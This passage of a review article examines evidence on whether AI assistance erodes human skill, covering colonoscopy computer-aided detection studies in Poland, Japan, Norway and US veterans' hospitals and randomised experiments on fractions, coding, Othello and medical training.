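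| Period | CADe | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Not yet installed | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off that day | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On that day | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after CADe was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

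The centres were part of ACCEPT, a randomised trial of CADe. Once CADe was introduced, it switched on or off automatically by date, so endoscopists did not choose which patients to examine with it. This makes the comparison between AI-on and AI-off days fairly trustworthy. But the six-point fall comes from comparing AI-off days with the months before anyone had CADe, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

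The adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4% is from before the centres had AI, though it is easy to mistake for the rate with AI. The endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with CADe on than they had before it arrived. They did slightly better on AI-on days than on AI-off days, but chance could easily produce a three-point gap in groups of this size. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, nevertheless states that the study "showed that AI can boost ADR".

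### Other explanations for the fall

Two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071). The lack of significance is weak evidence against a loss of skill, since the relative fall of about 20% is almost the same as the fall in ADR, and the number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

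The low rate with CADe on is a bigger problem for the skill-loss explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised ADR by about a fifth. The Polish endoscopists would have reached about 34% with CADe on if they had kept their earlier skill and gained that much, or stayed near 28% if they had lost some skill and CADe had made up for it. They reached only 25.3%. Detection was low whether CADe was on or off, as it would be if that winter's patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists had less time for each of them. Lost skill could produce the same pattern, but only if it affected parts of the work that CADe does not do. For example, the software can mark only what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to look behind the folds of the colon.

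The endoscopists became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Endoscopists with more patients may hurry, and people from a waiting list may differ from those seen earlier. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the suspension could have distorted their result.

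Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is the time endoscopists spend inspecting the lining of the colon as they pull the camera out. Those data would have helped to show whether the endoscopists hurried.

The later group also had a higher proportion of men (45.4%, compared with 38.0% in the earlier group). Men tend to have more adenomas, so ADR should have risen, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the fall more striking. But the later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which should have lowered ADR. The statistical adjustment grouped patients only as under 60 or 60 and over, so it may not have removed the whole effect of age. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

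ADR fell most at the two centres where it had been highest before CADe, from 39.7% to 27.6% at one and from 29.4% to 21.0% at the other. The published counts imply much smaller falls at the remaining two, from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A centre that found adenomas in 39.7% of patients partly through luck would probably have found fewer in the next few months, with or without AI. This could explain why ADR fell most where it had been highest, but not why it fell at all four centres, because a centre that had been unlucky before should have improved.

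A few endoscopists may also account for much of the decline. ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Because there were so few of them, this probably reflects the particular endoscopists more than women in general. Budzyń and colleagues warn that individual endoscopists performed too few colonoscopies for reliable conclusions about any one of them.

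The 19 endoscopists had not used CADe much. They did 734 colonoscopies with it on, about 39 each, not counting the ones they did while getting used to it or any screening examinations. They also continued to examine nearly half of their patients without it. It is hard to see how an ability built over decades could decay so quickly.

Budzyń and colleagues defend the short study period by arguing that experienced endoscopists' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. But if skills change that slowly, CADe is also less likely to have eroded them. The timing would better fit reduced effort on days without AI, which is the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest.

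### What critics and the authors made of it

Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, is mainly concerned that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. She also notes that the endoscopists' overall unaided ADR was 25.7%, below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to endoscopists in the United States.

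Some correspondents accepted that AI had changed how endoscopists work, but disagreed about whether this was harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they write, clinicians turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for small growths and more effort exposing hidden parts of the colon. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that clinicians need when AI is absent or wrong.

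The Polish data show little sign that endoscopists used the attention CADe freed to expose more of the colon. If they had, they should have found more adenomas with CADe on than before it was introduced, but they found fewer.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work without it. Separate measurement would at least reveal a decline. Regular work without AI may not prevent one, since the Polish endoscopists already worked without CADe about half the time, and their ADR was lowest on those days.

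Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, were more worried. They drew attention to sessile serrated lesions, which Budzyń and colleagues had not included in ADR. These growths can also become cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Levartovsky and Kopylov also cited an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists looked around the screen less when CADe was on. They want trainees to have periodic sessions without AI and structured tests of their competence.

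In reply, the Polish team agreed that skill loss could be greater for sessile serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but said a clinical trial would have to test this. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and wrote that the field now needs studies to establish whether the effect is real.

### Three years of unaided colonoscopies in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for much longer at a single hospital, Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital, which installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms. From January 2021 to December 2023, the hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without CADe, and the same endoscopists worked in both throughout.

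Okumura and colleagues used propensity score matching to pair patients whose recorded characteristics made them similarly likely to be examined with CADe. This left 4,712 patients, half examined with CADe and half without. The researchers then divided the endoscopists into high detectors, whose ADR before CADe was at least 25%, and low detectors, whose ADR was lower.

The researchers tracked performance with cumulative-sum analysis (CUSUM), which adds up results case by case instead of comparing two averages. In a simple version with a target adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 25%, an endoscopist gains 0.75 points for each patient with a detected adenoma and loses 0.25 points for each patient without one. If she finds adenomas in exactly 25 of 100 patients, her total is zero. With 30 it is plus 5, and with 20 it is minus 5. Plotted on a graph, her total rises while she is above the target and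 falls while she is below it. If her skill started to fade after a year, the line would bend downwards at about that point, whereas an average for the whole three years might hide the change.

For colonoscopies without computer-aided detection, the high detectors' curves rose at an increasing rate, and the low detectors' curves showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

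An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes this as the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It also praises CUSUM as independent of sample size, which is an overstatement. In the example above, chance alone would put an endoscopist with a true ADR of exactly 25% more than four points above or below zero after her first 100 patients about a third of the time. The editorial also mistakenly states that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

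The editorial acknowledges that the study took place in one hospital, excluded beginners and had developers of CADe systems on its team. Endoscopists at a hospital whose staff help develop the software may be unusually interested in detection and may know the tool's weaknesses well, so the result might not hold at an ordinary clinic.

Over three years, endoscopists could also have improved through ordinary experience, which could have offset any decline in their unaided ADR caused by CADe. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used CADe, so its results can't separate the two effects.

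Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that the endoscopists had found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the patients they examined without CADe. They suggested that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers in the group without CADe and 16 in the group with it. These cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so an endoscopist would hardly need software to see them. Okumura and colleagues thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed in ways the matching did not account for. The reply gives percentages that do not match its counts for groups of 2,356, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

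If that answer is right, it weakens the evidence on skill a little. Endoscopists have more to find in patients with more disease, so the unaided results may look better than they would have in a comparable group. The difference between the groups could hide a decline in skill, but only if that difference grew over the three years. According to the reply, the direct effects of CADe are difficult to separate from skills that endoscopists may have gained by using it, and caution is needed.

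### Taking CADe away again in Norway

Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work with and without CADe in random order. No such trial appears to have reported results by October 2026. The closest attempt at a replication is a Norwegian trial that shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 13 endoscopists at three clinics. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. Each worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to complete at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025.

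Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than ADR. A polyp is any growth on the lining of the colon, whether or not it is an adenoma.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced endoscopists, three did better after CADe and three did worse. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69, but it is compatible with a smaller one.

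The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while CADe was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the improvement did not last once CADe was off. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are less certain.

Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish endoscopists switched between days with and without AI, so they were still using CADe regularly when researchers measured their unaided performance. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. A typical colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after a typical one with CADe for the experienced group, and about six months after for the others. Any loss might therefore have faded after they stopped using CADe, and the average could have hidden a dip in the first few days.

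Even a temporary decline in detection would matter during downtime. An endoscopist whose software fails one morning would not have months to readjust, so her position would be more like that of the Polish endoscopists on days without AI.

Another possible reason for the Norwegian result is that the endoscopists largely ignored CADe and so lost little practice at finding polyps themselves. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with it than without it. Some found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it effectively. The result is therefore more reassuring about installing CADe in a clinic than about depending on it.

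Trainees may respond differently, because they are still learning what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training. ADR was 35.5% in the CADe-trained group and 30.3% in the other.

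This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the comparison involves only six people, and Orzeszko and colleagues did not randomly assign their training. One naturally gifted endoscopist could account for much of the difference, however many patients each examined. The CADe-trained group also spent about a minute longer inspecting the colon, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training may have taught this group to look more carefully.

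### Assisted detection in American veterans' hospitals

The largest study of CADe in routine care is Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. The US Veterans Health Administration installed CADe at 42 randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023. Another 97 served as controls. The analysis covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists.

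ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher where CADe was available. Endoscopists improved whether their earlier ADR had been high or low. Detection of sessile serrated lesions did not improve after adjustment.

The Veterans study is good evidence that making CADe available helps endoscopists find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier trials may have overstated this benefit, because in many of them the same endoscopists examined patients with and without CADe. If using CADe made them worse at working without it, the control group's results would be artificially low. In the Veterans study, the endoscopists in the control group worked at different facilities without the devices, and adenoma detection was still higher with CADe, so a decline caused by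 CADe cannot explain the whole benefit.

The VA study did not measure endoscopists' unaided skill, because its published adenoma detection rate mixes colonoscopies done with and without AI. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports that the researchers had no record of whether an endoscopist used computer-aided detection (CADe) in any particular colonoscopy. In a survey of 124 participating endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations.

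A rise in overall ADR could hide a fall in ADR without CADe. Suppose endoscopists used CADe for 80% of patients. Overall ADR would rise by 4.2 points if ADR rose by 5.25 points with CADe and did not change without it. It would also rise by 4.2 points if ADR rose by 6.75 points with CADe and fell by six points without it, as in Poland. Dominitz and colleagues state that the effect on endoscopists' unaided skill remains undetermined.

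An editorial published with the study warned that trainees could come to depend on CADe, and that it could hide their lack of skill until it was taken away, according to the summary in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). A quarter of the endoscopists in the survey were worried about over-reliance.

Results from other trials differ on how much CADe helps and whom it helps. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without. But a trial at her hospital found no benefit, and the hospital's endoscopy unit stopped using the software. A trial of 1,373 patients in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, a collection of conference abstracts, also found almost no difference in ADR, at 54.7% with CADe and 53.9% without. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026)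 reported a slightly higher ADR with CADe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In Norway, only the less experienced endoscopists benefited from CADe, the reverse of the pattern in the Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. If deskilling happens because software takes over part of the work, it should be greatest among the endoscopists who rely on CADe most, but none of these trials tested that.

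According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), most of the extra adenomas that endoscopists find with CADe are tiny, and the deskilling studies are inconsistent. No randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. A fall in unaided ADR would be most worrying if endoscopists were missing larger or more dangerous growths, and the Polish study was too small to show whether they were.

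### A trial that could identify the cause

To separate lost skill from the other explanations, researchers would need to randomise endoscopists as well as patients. They could measure everyone's unaided ADR for several months, then give half of the endoscopists CADe for every colonoscopy over the next year while the rest worked without it. They would then switch it off for everyone and measure unaided ADR again. A screening programme closing or waiting lists growing during the study would affect both groups, so a larger fall among the endoscopists who had used CADe would be hard to blame on anything else.

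Patients would also need random assignment, so that neither group of endoscopists received the easier cases. Researchers should also record withdrawal time and the number of patients on each day's list, to check whether the CADe group had started working faster.

All the endoscopists could also watch the same colonoscopy recordings without AI and mark every growth they saw. Differences between patients, or in how busy the endoscopists were, could not then affect the scores. Recordings cannot test how well someone steers the camera or exposes hidden parts of the colon, so they would have to supplement real examinations.

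To distinguish lost ability from reduced effort after CADe is off, researchers could also tell a randomly chosen half of each group that a colleague will review their recordings. If that alone brings the former CADe users back to the level of their colleagues, they still have the skill and had stopped using it fully. If they remain worse when they know someone is checking, and improve only after weeks of practice, lost skill is the better explanation.

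A crossover version would later swap the groups and repeat the process. Crossover trials normally assume that the effect of the first treatment has worn off before the second begins, but here researchers want to detect a lasting effect. The first period, before anyone changes groups, would therefore provide the cleanest evidence.

The trial would have to be large. A standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in Poland, and about 3,400 for a difference half that size. They would need even more to allow for differences between endoscopists. Recruiting a group that has never used CADe will also become harder. After its own study, the Veterans Health Administration decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

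## What controlled experiments show about work done after AI is removed

A randomised trial could show whether CADe itself weakens endoscopists' unaided detection, but nobody has reported one. Researchers have run shorter trials on fractions, reading, computer code and games, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the usual result is that AI can improve performance while people have it, but their later unaided performance is unchanged or worse. The outcome varies substantially with how the interaction with the AI is designed.

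Random assignment solves the main problem with the Polish study, where the patients and the workload changed at about the time the software arrived. In a randomised experiment, both groups take the final test under the same conditions, and their starting abilities differ only by chance. If the AI group does worse by more than chance would explain, its earlier use of AI is the likely cause.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that people who practised with AI may have improved even if they score below a group that practised unaided. A lower score therefore does not necessarily show a loss of skill. Suppose two groups of beginners both start at 50 out of 100, and after an hour's practice the unaided group scores 70 and the AI group scores 60. The AI group has lost no skill but has learned less, which is never-skilling on a small scale.

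Most of these experiments also last an hour or less and test people immediately afterwards. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot might make someone less willing to work through a problem, but it could hardly erode an ability built over decades. Sessions this short cannot show whether small effects would accumulate over years of daily use or disappear by the next morning. Trattner therefore recommends testing people again after a delay, on problems they have not seen before.

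### Fractions, reading and code

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. In the first, 354 Americans recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could consult the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three unaided.

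The AI group solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Participants knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this first result. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a participant with AI could pass that threshold without understanding fractions. Together with a check for inattention, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group had lost many of its weakest members before the comparison.

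In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, then removed it when they removed the AI group's assistant. Among the 585 people they analysed, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. The gap was still statistically significant but had shrunk from 17 points to six, so the exclusions may have produced much of the original difference. The AI group skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference could easily be chance.

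The third experiment used reading comprehension questions and included 168 people after exclusions. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

In all three experiments, the difference between groups in problems skipped was about half the difference in correct answers. If people could have solved the problems they skipped, lack of effort caused roughly half of the harm. The Polish researchers offered a similar explanation for the fall in adenoma detection.

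Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, making unaided work feel harder. People would then turn to AI more readily, which would make unaided work feel harder still. If so, dependence on AI could reinforce itself even without liability law contributing to it. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Lenharo describes a trial closer to professional work, in which Shen and Tamkin, from the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers also prompted half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%.

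The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Engineers need that skill to decide when to reject AI-written code, so the result bears on the loop's third link, in which weaker skill makes the AI's mistakes harder to recognise. But the task used a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that the engineers did not already know, so the result shows a failure to learn a new skill rather than the loss of an existing one. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had only about 26 people.

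Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model did better during practice than those without AI, but worse on a later unaided exam. Another group used an AI tutor that gave hints and withheld full solutions. Trattner writes that this tutor largely removed the harm, while Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as partial. In both accounts, students learned no more with the tutor than they would have without AI.

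Some evidence suggests the harm can outlast the session. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still performed worse later.

### Experiments that found little or no harm

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave similar fraction problems to 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants practised on ten problems and then did six unaided. Those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant solved 62% of the final problems, while those who had practised without one solved 65%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out harm as large as that in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

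The assistant's design may explain why the difference was smaller. It offered guidance by default and gave a full solution only when participants explicitly asked for one. Fewer than 40% ever did, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

Maier and colleagues had also told participants that they would take the final test without AI, which gave them a reason to practise for it. Liu and colleagues gave no warning, which is more like what happens when a server fault takes CADe offline during colonoscopies.

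Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people with university degrees logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using a set of clues. Everyone began and ended with an unaided session. In the 20 minutes between, a control group continued unaided while two other groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object. Each request lost participants points, and the researchers randomly assigned how many.

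In the last session, accuracy was almost the same in all three groups, but people who had been able to get help cheaply took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds in the group without AI. Access to cheap help seems to have slowed their later work.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who asked for help did worse in the final unaided session than people who never asked, correctly placing 3.42 objects per minute compared with 3.86. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because the researchers randomised the price of help but let each person decide whether to ask for it. People who found the puzzles difficult had more reason to ask and would probably have done worse anyway. Almost everyone also improved between the two unaided sessions, so at most the AI users improved less than the others.

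Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied the board games Connect Four and Othello in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. In Othello, the player with more discs on the 64-square board at the end wins. One group of 111 people played the end of an Othello game with an AI coach, and another 100 people played it alone. The coached players finished with 27.3 discs on average and the others with 21.5. When both groups then played two similar endings unaided, the coached players averaged only a quarter of a disc more, a difference well within chance.

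On average, the coaching made people neither better nor worse at the game. Trattner cites a similar result from Karny and colleagues (2024), who tested people on a changing decision task. AI helped while it was available, but the researchers detected no loss of skill or lasting benefit afterwards.

Overall, the results for coding are less alarming than those of Shen and Tamkin's trial. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

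### Asking for answers or for explanations

People differ greatly in how they use the same assistant. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group what they had mainly used it for:

| Reported use of AI | Participants | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
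| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the AI for answers may have done worse than those who asked for hints at least partly because they were weaker at fractions or less motivated to begin with. People who chose not to use the AI did much better than the control group, although neither group had its help, probably because people who were good at fractions or keen to practise saw no need for it. If so, those who asked for answers probably included more people who would have struggled anyway. The groups had scored similarly on the initial test, but it contained only three easy problems and may have missed real differences.

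Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. Players who explained their reasoning to the AI more often tended to do better unaided, and those who more often asked what move to make tended to do worse. One 69-year-old began with "where?!" and typed "now?" for each of the next four moves, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This player narrowly won with the AI's help, finishing with 33 discs, but averaged 24 without it. Another player asked the AI about general strategy and never asked for a move. That player lost badly with the AI's help, finishing with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 without it, one of the best results in the study.

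Players who think about the board may simply be more inclined to explain themselves. Li and colleagues tried to account for this using measures of skill from before the AI was available, and the association remained. But they caution that those measures barely predicted how well people played unaided, so they cannot rule this out.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate how often people asked for help from how much they thought first. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, although the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero. The number of requests did not predict improvement. Because people chose how long to work alone, the result does not prove that waiting longer would have helped them.

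Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied the kind of help people received. Bastani and colleagues' experiment, for example, included a tutor that gave hints. Buçinca and colleagues (2025), cited by Trattner, varied how an AI explained its recommendations for physical exercise. People made better unaided decisions immediately afterwards when the AI had given contrastive explanations, which compare the recommended option with an alternative, than when it had explained only the recommendation.

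Maier and colleagues left the assistant's answers available and tried to change how people used them. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message describing how much of the work they had handed to the AI, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer. Participants who saw the messages solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with about 60% for AI users who did not see them.

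The improvement in test scores is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Maier and colleagues had planned to test only for a benefit, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The comparison group also included people who earned more points for asking for less help. They used the assistant less but solved only 58% of the final problems, the lowest score of any group. Participants who received only the messages scored 67%, close to the 65% of those who had never had AI, so at best the messages seem to have prevented a loss.

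AI can also help people learn when it gives them hints they would not otherwise have had. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people given the tutors' hints.

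Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that people sometimes get round the restrictions. An overworked junior doctor could easily do so with a chatbot on her phone.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to CADe. An endoscopist cannot ask it for a hint or an explanation, but it does not give her a complete answer either. It draws a box on the screen, and she still has to decide what the marked patch is. Wu and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which the effects of AI depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention. CADe mainly directs attention. A chatbot that proposes a diagnosis is much more like the assistants that Liu and colleagues tested.

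### Trainees in medicine

Never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place because of reliance on AI, is a particular concern in medicine. But the few controlled studies of trainees are small, and they have not found that AI-supported training weakens skill.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* randomly assigned students to conventional training or training with AI that marked decay on dental x-rays. Afterwards, the two groups diagnosed decay between the teeth with similar accuracy, and the AI group could still read x-rays without the software. The AI training was brief and the students had already completed a course in reading x-rays, so the training had little chance to improve or weaken their skills.

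*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a small trial with a more positive result. Twelve radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, using computer-aided diagnosis or working with an expert teacher. Average scores were 38 for those who studied alone, 52 for those who used the software and 54 for those who had the teacher. Those who studied alone did much worse, but with so few residents, a couple of unusually able people in one group could account for much of the difference. The software also replaced a teacher in this trial, whereas never-skilling happens when software replaces the trainee's own practice.

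*Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound* reports a pilot trial in which trainee anaesthetists learned to find a nerve behind the knee. Those who trained with AI needed less time to discuss their performance afterwards and were more satisfied with the training, but the groups' success rates did not differ significantly. In the small colonoscopy comparison, endoscopists who had trained with CADe also did no worse unaided than those who had trained without it.

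In these studies, AI was part of a programme meant to teach the skill. But trainees who use AI to get through a day's work may have nobody to check whether they could have reached the answer themselves, and a hospital under pressure benefits if they finish quickly. Liu and colleagues' participants were in a similar position when they copied answers to fraction problems. A trial that randomly assigned residents to work with or without AI on their ordinary cases for a year, then tested them unaided, would provide much more evidence about never-skilling than another study of a short course.

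### Whether people notice the difference

According to Maier and colleagues, the students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment who had practised with unrestricted AI did not realise that this had made them perform worse. People who could tell that their unaided performance had suffered might practise more or ask a colleague to check their work. Physicians who told the American Medical Association that they had little concern about their own skills could be mistaken in the same way as the students.

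After the unaided Othello games in Li and colleagues' study, players who had earlier had an AI coach rated their success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, while those who had never had one rated theirs at 2.51. The coached players had performed no better, but they may have carried over some confidence from the game they had played with help.

Failure can still be obvious to the person who fails. The player who had asked only "where?!" and "now?" rated their success at 6 after the coached game and 1 after the unaided games. But Othello players can count the discs at the end of a game, whereas an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually sees no sign of the mistake and may not learn of it for years, if ever.

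Overconfidence did not appear in every study. Maier and colleagues asked participants to predict their scores before the final test and found no significant differences between groups in how accurate the predictions were. The trainee anaesthetists who learned with AI reported more confidence than the others, but their success rate was not significantly higher. Their extra confidence could have been justified, since the pilot trial may have been too small to detect a real improvement.

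Supervisors who see only work done with AI may also misjudge how well people will do without it. Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle session to predict performance in the final, unaided one. Their predictions were too high for people who had asked the AI for help and too low for those who had not. In Othello, players who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it. A department that ranked its endoscopists by their results with CADe could therefore misjudge who would cope best during downtime.

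### Skills people already have

Most of these experiments measure how well people learn something new or improve at an unfamiliar task. Liu and colleagues' work on fractions comes closer to testing an established skill, because adults have usually learned fractions at school. In the second experiment, the share of problems solved by people who used AI mainly for answers fell by 11 percentage points between the initial and final tests, while the control group's share stayed almost level. A few minutes of AI use is unlikely to have made people forget how to add fractions, and many participants may have stopped trying. The people who used AI mainly for answers had also chosen to use it that way, and the two tests contained different problems.

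In a preprint discussed by Margondai and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of those who used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. They may have paid little attention to the text rather than lost the ability to write. A published critique has also identified problems with the analysis.

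Longer studies exist, but they lack some of the advantages of an experiment. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), in which people used an AI to help them judge whether claims were true. Over the four weeks, they became less accurate at judging new claims unaided immediately after using the AI. The study had no comparison group that went without AI throughout, so the decline may have occurred because the later claims were harder or the participants grew tired of the task.

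In a working paper, Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study period is much closer to long-term use than a 15-minute session is. But the students were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, so the estimate depends on whether the researchers correctly accounted for other reasons adopters' scores might have changed. The students were also still learning the material, so the result is better evidence of never-skilling than of deskilling.

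This gap in the evidence has a practical explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that controlled studies can measure what people learn, but not on the scale at which they now use AI, and that usage data cover very large numbers of people but do not show what they have learned. A law firm's records, for example, might show how often its solicitors used a drafting tool but not whether they could still draft a contract alone.

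The experiments include almost no practising professionals. For doctors, Sánchez found only the Polish study, which was not randomised. The Norwegian trial had no group that never used CADe. Trattner reviews no experiments on practising lawyers or accountants. The closest example is Shen and Tamkin's trial of software engineers, but it tested whether the engineers had learned an unfamiliar library, not whether they had become worse at work they already knew how to do.

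## Lessons on skill loss from aviation and accounting

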